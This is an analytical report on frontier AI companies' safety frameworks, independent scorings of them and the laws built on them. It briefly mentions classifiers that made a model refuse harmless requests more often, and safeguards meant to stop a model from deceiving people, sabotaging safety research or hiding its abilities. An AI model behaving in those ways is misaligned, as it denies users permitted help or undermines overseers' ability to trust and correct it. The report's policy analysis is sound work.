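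The safeguards had two parts. One was security for the weights, which Anthropic expected to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. The other was protection against misuse, above all for biological and other weapons. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described four layers:

- Access controls would match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted safety tester could have fewer restrictions.
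- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would check requests and answers as the model produced them.
- Slower and more thorough checks would look for misuse that the first classifiers had missed.
- A response team would find new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to stop them.

These measures cost money and inconvenience customers. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a prototype of the classifiers made a model 23.7% more expensive to run and made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often. The version used for Opus 4 may have cost less, and Anthropic did not publish a total for ASL-3. But a company that only wanted to look as if it had a policy could have avoided the expense by concluding that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

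The evidence would probably have allowed Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 without the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not shown that the model crossed the biological threshold, but it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer confidently rule this out. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, it separately assessed Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, and ruled out ASL-3 for that model. This suggests that the threshold affected Anthropic's decisions, and it is good evidence against the claim that a company will always interpret an awkward result in its own favour.

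The decision did not test the pause commitment, because the safeguards were ready when Anthropic released the model. Since version 2.0, the company had also given itself more ways to avoid a halt. If it could not meet the ASL-3 standard at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. It expected to have to withdraw a model or delete its weights only rarely. This is sensible if the interim measures do provide that assurance, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether they did.

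### From an extreme emergency to a competitor clause

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the clause in version 2.0 dealt with ordinary competition. The table compares both with the clause OpenAI adopted in its Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, from October 2024 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
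| What triggers it | An emergency such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | A rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | A rival develops or releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards |
| How far the company may go | A "substantial loosening", if AI would help to defend against the threat | No limit stated | Safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm |
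| What the company must do | Consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate | Confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change and share information to support its claim to be safer than the rival |

Anthropic reversed its earlier reasoning about competitors. In 2023, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to pose one, citing the need to avoid a "race to the bottom." In version 2.0 of its policy, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if other companies' models posed such a risk, because the extra risk from its own models, called marginal risk, would then be small.

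The difficulty with this reasoning is that small contributions add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that one company releases an unprotected model that creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and every other company that drops its safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points. Four more companies could each say truthfully that their own contribution was small, but together they would raise the risk to 2.2%, and more than half of it would come from companies that had used the clause.

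The practical case for such a clause is that a careful company may achieve little by stopping alone. Someone who accepts this might still want the company to describe the danger concretely, for instance by publishing how many deaths a year it expects its own models to cause. Anthropic promised only to acknowledge the overall level of risk.

Anthropic put the new clause in a footnote and did not list it in the change log. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity says the company always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The versions from October 2024 onwards did include that warning, but the 2023 clause was much narrower. No model was close to needing ASL-3 in October 2024, so Anthropic was not trying to escape an immediate obligation. But it gave no reason to think its earlier worry about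 a race to the bottom had been mistaken.

OpenAI's clause has better protections than Anthropic's. It requires OpenAI to stay safer than the rival, which should stop companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards to match each other, provided that outsiders can verify the comparison. It also applies only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was merely "on track" to cross a threshold. But OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no such clause, so OpenAI also loosened its rules by adding one.

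OpenAI published its revision the day before it released two new models, o3 and o4-mini. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, saying it would handle political manipulation and similar misuse through its rules for users and models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had dropped a requirement to test versions of a model tuned for dangerous tasks and had left this out of its list of changes. Such tests show what a determined user might get out of a model, so dropping the requirement is a clearer sign of weakening than the decision about persuasion, which OpenAI announced and explained.

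OpenAI does not appear to have needed the competitor clause to release those models, because it judged them to be below its High threshold. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as High for biology. OpenAI added safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

### Google DeepMind and the meaning of "release"

A company can also weaken a promise without changing its wording. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google promised to be open about how it put its safety commitments into practice and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models, though it kept the right to withhold sensitive details. On 25 March 2025, it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report.

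Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card (a short document describing a model and its tests) when the model became generally available. Google published a brief card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

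The Seoul text set no deadline for a report, so it is hard to settle whether Google broke its word. Calling a release experimental is a poor reason to delay information about a model's dangers, because a model that anyone can use may be misused whatever the company calls it. Experimental releases are still defensible, since they let a company find problems before it relies on a model more widely. A change log would not have recorded Google's decision to delay, because Google had not changed any text.

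The parliamentarians asked Google to define "deployment" as an ordinary person would understand it, to set a timetable for publishing its safety evaluations, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model.

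## How specific the policies are: what the published scorings found

Critics could not prove that Google had broken its Seoul promise, partly because Google had never set a deadline for its safety reports. SaferAI has tried to measure how common such gaps are across the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and the best earned 34%. One co-author, Siméon Campos, wrote the 2023 essay against Anthropic's first policy.

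### SaferAI's scores

The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI sorted them into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them (which includes setting a risk tolerance and thresholds), treating them with safeguards, and governance. It scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, producing 780 scores in all. The researchers published their reasoning, the passages they relied on, and suggestions for improvement. They gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will".

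SaferAI first published the study in December 2025 and has since revised it, but the scores still apply to the frameworks in the table. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy in February 2026.

| Company | Framework scored | Overall | Identifying | Analysing | Treating | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
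| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
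| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, the step that Campos had found missing in 2023. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. OpenAI and xAI gave figures for how severe a harm would have to be, but neither said what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while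 xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's example of a complete risk tolerance is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Anthropic came first overall but scored only 7% on risk tolerance.

The companies also wrote little about looking for unknown risks before release. Nine scored 0% on this, and the other three scored 10% or less. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, meaning a model that acts against its developers' wishes. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on this.

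The policies were more specific about security, where companies could borrow from ordinary computer security. Amazon scored 74% for security measures that fill nearly three pages and include named encryption standards. The best score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. No company set a measurable target for these safeguards, such as blocking 99% of attempted jailbreaks.

A company can cover a subject in its framework without promising much. METR checked each framework for nine common elements and found that all twelve had safeguards on use, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and that eleven covered security for the model's weights. But SaferAI found that seven of the twelve companies had written nothing about internal audit and eight had nothing resembling an executive risk officer. METR also found that nine companies addressed the timing or frequency of tests, but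 SaferAI scored only five of them above 10% for committing to a regular schedule.

Two companies made their policies less specific while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind removed the twofold speed-up figure from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. xAI also put specific capability thresholds in a draft but dropped them from its final framework in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may reflect learning or only a change in what a company publishes, but xAI and Google DeepMind did not explain them well enough for outsiders to tell.

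### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, three times the median score. An example with three of the real criteria, weighted equally for simplicity, shows how the ceiling is calculated.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best score of any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
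| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% (G42) |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Average | 53% | 47% | 85% |

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and promised a yearly outside review of its procedures, but had no standing advisory committee. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, but no risk officer. On these three criteria, a company with Anthropic's officer, G42's audits and OpenAI's committee would score 85%, but no actual company scores above 53%. In the full scoring, external audit counts three times as much as either of the other two.

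The ceiling weakens the excuse that companies can't be expected to promise more, since at least one company has already made each of these promises. But a company whose models are nowhere near its thresholds risks little by making a promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considered leading developers. G42, for example, can promise a yearly external audit without much risk that the auditor will delay an important release. The ceiling is therefore better evidence that a company can write a commitment down than that a leading company could keep it under pressure.

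The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, and lowest for risk analysis, at 39%. SaferAI suggests that companies have not adopted governance practices that are well established elsewhere, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If that is right, companies have less excuse for low scores on governance than on risk analysis.

### Why outsiders cannot compare the thresholds

Most of the leading companies have a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons, but the wording differs considerably, as four examples show.

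| Company | Whom the model would help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | What was online in 2023 |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
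| Amazon | People who are not experts | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably make and use a weapon | Other publicly available research or tools |

A new model might give a novice a lot of help, but no more than a rival's public model already gives. OpenAI would have to ignore the rival's model because it did not exist in 2021. Amazon could count it among the publicly available tools and conclude that the new model adds nothing. The two companies could therefore apply their own rules honestly to identical models and reach opposite results.

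*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with cyberattack thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold before Google DeepMind's if, for instance, very few people had access to it. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the category in version 3.0. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders may be unable to check even one company's conclusion about its own model.

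Anterola and colleagues propose translating each threshold into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. They do this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then adjust for how widely the company releases the model. A regulator could use the result to set a common minimum, and companies could still be stricter.

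Figures for the calculation are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a company defined "severe scale" as $1 billion of extra harm a year, and its model would increase cybercrime by 0.5%, the extra harm would be $2.5 billion on the central estimate but only $500 million at the bottom of the range. The company could say it was below its threshold by choosing the lower estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for attack rates and success rates as illustrative, so the method shows what an outsider would need to know but does not yet provide a usable limit.

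### Did companies keep an earlier set of promises?

SaferAI scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks. The best comparison for seeing how companies treat voluntary promises in practice is the eight commitments they made to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, and nine more joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

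Security for model weights had the worst results. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores average 17%.) A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and some signatories hardly develop models.

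Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of the sixteen made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step because the White House text did not say what would be enough.

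Two of the researchers scored every indicator independently and disagreed on about a quarter of them. They attributed this largely to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much companies had published. The disagreement is useful evidence on the charge of vagueness, because both researchers read the same documents carefully and had no obvious reason to favour any company. If they often disagreed about whether a company had kept a promise, the company could probably defend either answer.

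The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have done the same without signing. It also provides little evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to halt, because none of the eight commitments required a company to stop developing a valuable model. Stopping would be a much larger sacrifice than publishing a report or joining an industry group.

### How far to trust the scorings

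SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter rules, designed the benchmark and did the scoring. As disclosed in the study, it also helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. The best score for external audit in the example above therefore went to a document that SaferAI helped draft. This has little effect on the main result, because leaving G42 out would lower the overall peer ceiling by only about 1.5 percentage points under the published weights.

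SaferAI published its reasons, so readers can check its judgements, and some of those judgements are questionable. It gave xAI and Anthropic 50% each for their policies on halting development, although xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances, while Anthropic promised to pause training if its security was inadequate. Google DeepMind scored 10%, yet METR found conditions for halting development in Google DeepMind's framework and not in xAI's. SaferAI also criticised Anthropic for narrowing its rule on insiders without a justification, although Anthropic had published one in its change log.

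Small differences between companies therefore mean little. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI could disappear if a scorer read a few sentences differently. The finding that no company reached 25% on risk tolerance is more reliable, because it would take many misreadings to produce it and readers can easily check whether a framework contains a probability.

The absolute scores are also less damning than they look, because SaferAI deliberately compared a young industry's practices with ones that took other industries decades to develop, and described the benchmark as aspirational. Nobody knows what score would make a company safe enough. A company could also earn credit for setting a precise threshold even if that threshold was far too high.

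A framework may also be a poor guide to what the company does. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, and an impressive document would score well even if the company ignored it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

For the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, outside experts assessed nine companies' practices as well as their frameworks. The institute is hardly neutral either, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

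The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still took the top places. The index covers many other subjects, so a company can lead it while weakening its most important promise. A company's pause commitment is therefore a better guide to whether it would halt than its overall grade.

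Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in all three scorings, though not always in that order, which makes it less likely that their places reflect one organisation's preferences. But all three relied heavily on what companies published, so they may all favour companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the companies for its previous edition, and five of the eight responded, according to Fortune (2025). Survey answers can fill gaps in the public record, but they are also the companies' own accounts.

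### The case for leaving some things open

Companies have defended their vague thresholds in the frameworks themselves. Microsoft wrote that thresholds described in words "offer important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Cohere left out some dangers that other companies track, including self-replicating models, because it considered the research on them immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

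The strongest support for the companies comes from Anterola and colleagues, who tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological weapons but concluded that there was too little evidence. This supports the objection to Campos's method that a precise figure may still be only a guess.

However, the evidence is less thin in some areas. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common threshold based on whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, and considered it consistent with all three leading companies' wording. A company could also publish a provisional figure and explain what evidence would change it.

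Scientific uncertainty is an even weaker reason to be vague about governance. A company doesn't need to know how to measure biological risk before deciding whether its board can overrule the chief executive, or whether outside auditors may publish their findings without the company's approval. None of the twelve companies promised auditors that freedom. SaferAI found that the gap between the typical company and the best one was largest in governance.

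Stelling and colleagues leave open what the frameworks are for. Flexibility is useful if a company mainly uses its framework to develop its own methods. But if governments and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, they need to know in advance what would count as a breach. This matters more now that laws refer to the frameworks, because a regulator can't easily enforce a statement that says only what a company "may" do.

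### What an outsider could have predicted

The charge of vagueness is too broad if it means that the frameworks committed companies to nothing. Under the versions SaferAI scored, an outsider could predict when Anthropic would next have to run a full set of tests, because the company had specified limits in both months and effective compute. An outsider could also predict that OpenAI would add safeguards before releasing a model it had judged to be above its High threshold. For most companies, outsiders could tell how the company would decide whether to release a model, and often who would decide. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing this process.

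Those people's decisions were much harder to predict. Readers could not have worked out from Anthropic's policy that Claude Opus 4 would need ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Sonnet 4 would not. Even with all the test results, an outsider would have had to guess what Anthropic meant by "significantly".

The same problem arises once a company has added safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI did not say how often they could fail. Its leaders decide whether to accept the remaining risk, although a board committee can overrule them. Two careful leadership teams could apply the same text to the same safeguards and disagree about whether to release the model.

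A long halt was the hardest decision to predict, particularly if competitors had not stopped. The competitor clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed them to lower their safeguards but did not require it. Meta's framework was clearer, though not stricter. Meta promised to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk. An outsider could therefore predict that Meta would probably continue development if a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible.

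## How the policies entered law, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than criticism. By July 2026, the European Union and three American states had passed laws that rely on such frameworks, and a company can be fined for ignoring its own. California, the first of the three states to legislate, still lets each company decide what to commit to in its framework.

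### A promise in Seoul and a veto in Sacramento

The sixteen companies that signed up at the Seoul summit in May 2024 accepted a common outline for their frameworks. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it chose them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or release the model. Each company was also supposed to define its thresholds so that someone could check whether a model had crossed them.

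The text named nobody to check whether companies complied, set no penalty if they didn't, and gave governments no way to make them comply. Companies could change their approach as long as they published their reasons. Only ten of the original sixteen companies appear on METR's list of published frameworks. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

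A reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were a historic first, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A month earlier, Politico had reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given the government's testers the early access to models agreed at Bletchley Park. The department answered a question about law by pointing to a voluntary promise, but a press office's reply on the day of a summit is weak evidence of what ministers would have done without such promises.

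California's legislators wanted more. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes its main requirements:

- Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely.
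- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- An independent auditor had to check its compliance, under standards set by a new state board.
- If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

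For a model that cost $100 million in computing, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The state's attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to change what it was doing.

Legislators knew about the companies' promises and did not think they were enough. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Wiener argued that the bill would make large developers do what they had already voluntarily promised.

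Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the companies' policies made a law unnecessary. He commissioned the expert report that shaped the next bill.

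### Following a rule and choosing it

A road law can set a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, or it can make each haulage company publish a limit for its own drivers and fine the company when a driver exceeds it. Under the second kind of law, a company can be fined when its lorries travel at 55 if it published a limit of 50, but not when they travel at 85 if it published a limit of 90. This law lets the public learn what each company allows and catch it lying, but it doesn't stop any company from choosing a dangerous speed.

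SB 1047 was mostly a law of the first type, although it set its limit with the word "unreasonable" rather than a number, and a court would have had to interpret that word. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is mostly of the second type.

| Measure | What the company must write | Who judges whether it is good enough | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A framework with thresholds for intolerable risk | Nobody | None |
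| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | A safety protocol, before training | Auditors, the attorney general and the courts | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for a repeat |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, 2025 | A framework, and a report on each of the most powerful models | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | A framework covering ten subjects, and a report on each new model | The company; the attorney general can sue if it breaks its own rules | $1 million per violation |
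| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | A framework close to California's | Mostly the company, with a new state office to oversee reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

### What SB 53 demands

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security for model weights and risks from internal use of its models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that rarely used outside assessors could probably comply by saying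 so.

The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold for severity of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. It doesn't specify how likely such an incident must be, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". Campos found the same gap in Anthropic's first policy.

The law is stricter than several companies' own rules in one respect. It excludes dangers from information that anyone could already get in much the same form, but only from a source other than this type of AI model. A company therefore can't discount a danger because a rival's chatbot already provides similar information, as Anthropic's 2023 baseline allowed. However, the company still writes the thresholds it tests against.

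SB 53 also contains duties that no voluntary policy could impose on every large developer:

- A company must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn the relevant authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- It must regularly send that office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.
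- It may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a breach of the law.
- It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it.

The state can learn from these reports, but the public will learn much less, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

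The bill was tougher earlier in 2025. The committee listed the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers have no such protection under this law. They also limited several types of reportable incident to cases in which someone had been harmed, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

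The loss of the audits was less serious than it sounds, because they would not have caught a company whose rules were too weak. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditors would have checked each year whether a developer complied with its own protocol. However, the expert report had recommended independent evaluation, and the final law only requires a company to describe its use of outside evaluators.

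### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU began work on its AI Act in 2021, so its law did not start from the companies' policies. The act puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The regulator can include other models based on factors such as how many businesses use them.

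The act's duties are broad, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and its safety chapter draws heavily on the companies' frameworks. A company that signs must write a framework, state how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office on each model covered. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

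The Code comes closer than SB 53 to what Campos wanted, because a regulator can question the level of risk a company considers acceptable, though the company still proposes that level itself. The Commission could impose fines only from August 2026, so it is too early to know how strict it will be. The fines could be larger than under SB 53, reaching 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

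New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing to amendments that cut these to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text into line with California's SB 53. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

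MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, suggested a reason for copying California besides pleasing the industry: aligned laws in two large states might better withstand federal preemption. Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Illinois then went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. The three state laws are otherwise similar, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

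### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose a company promises that its filters will block at least 99% of attempted jailbreaks in testing, measures 98% and releases the model anyway. Under SB 53 it has failed to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A second company that promised only "appropriate" filters and released its model after measuring 90% would probably have broken no rule, even though its safeguards are worse.

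A lawyer at the first company would have good reason to recommend the second company's wording. The trade associations that opposed SB 53 wanted to limit this kind of legal risk. They asked that companies get 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error.

The incentive may not be very strong, though. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If the fine is too small to make a company keep an expensive promise, it is also too small to be the main reason companies avoid precise promises. Publicly breaking the law would probably hurt a company more than the fine. Companies also had other reasons to be vague, since xAI had softened its framework before SB 53 passed.

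The rule on amendments is a more obvious weakness. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to be a good one. The company could therefore drop a requirement, release a model that would have failed it, and explain the change weeks later. This is still an improvement on the voluntary system, under which Anthropic deleted its promise to keep enough money for a pause and did not record the change in its log.

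Anthropic responded to the law in December 2025 by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework, which Williams and Freund describe as separate from the RSP and intended to meet the company's statutory obligations. The framework covers cyberattacks, for which the RSP had no threshold, so in that respect the law made Anthropic write down more than it had volunteered. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond what the law required.

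The separation has an advantage for safety, because a company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without making each one a legal risk. But it also means that the best-known promises may not be enforceable. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment from the RSP in February 2026, and the law did not require the company to keep that commitment.

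The law probably still applies to the RSP in part. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. The law also defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing such risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the RSP meets this definition. Until a court considers the question, the division between the two documents is only Anthropic's reading of the law.

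OpenAI's public dispute over SB 53, by contrast, concerned the wording of its original voluntary framework.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

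OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the extra safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. It said it had concluded from tests and the judgement of its internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

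Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, didn't think the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

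The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty over the complaint has become public, so it remains an allegation. But the dispute gives critics of vague thresholds a concrete example. OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the tests, interpreted the rule when the case arose, and then defended itself by citing the ambiguity of its own wording. Even if OpenAI interpreted the rule correctly, an outsider could not have been sure of that from the framework.

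Under SB 53, critics could point to a published text that a company had a legal duty to follow, which they could not do in 2023. The Midas Project did so, and OpenAI had to explain itself. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law required so little.

### A hack that SB 53 did not cover

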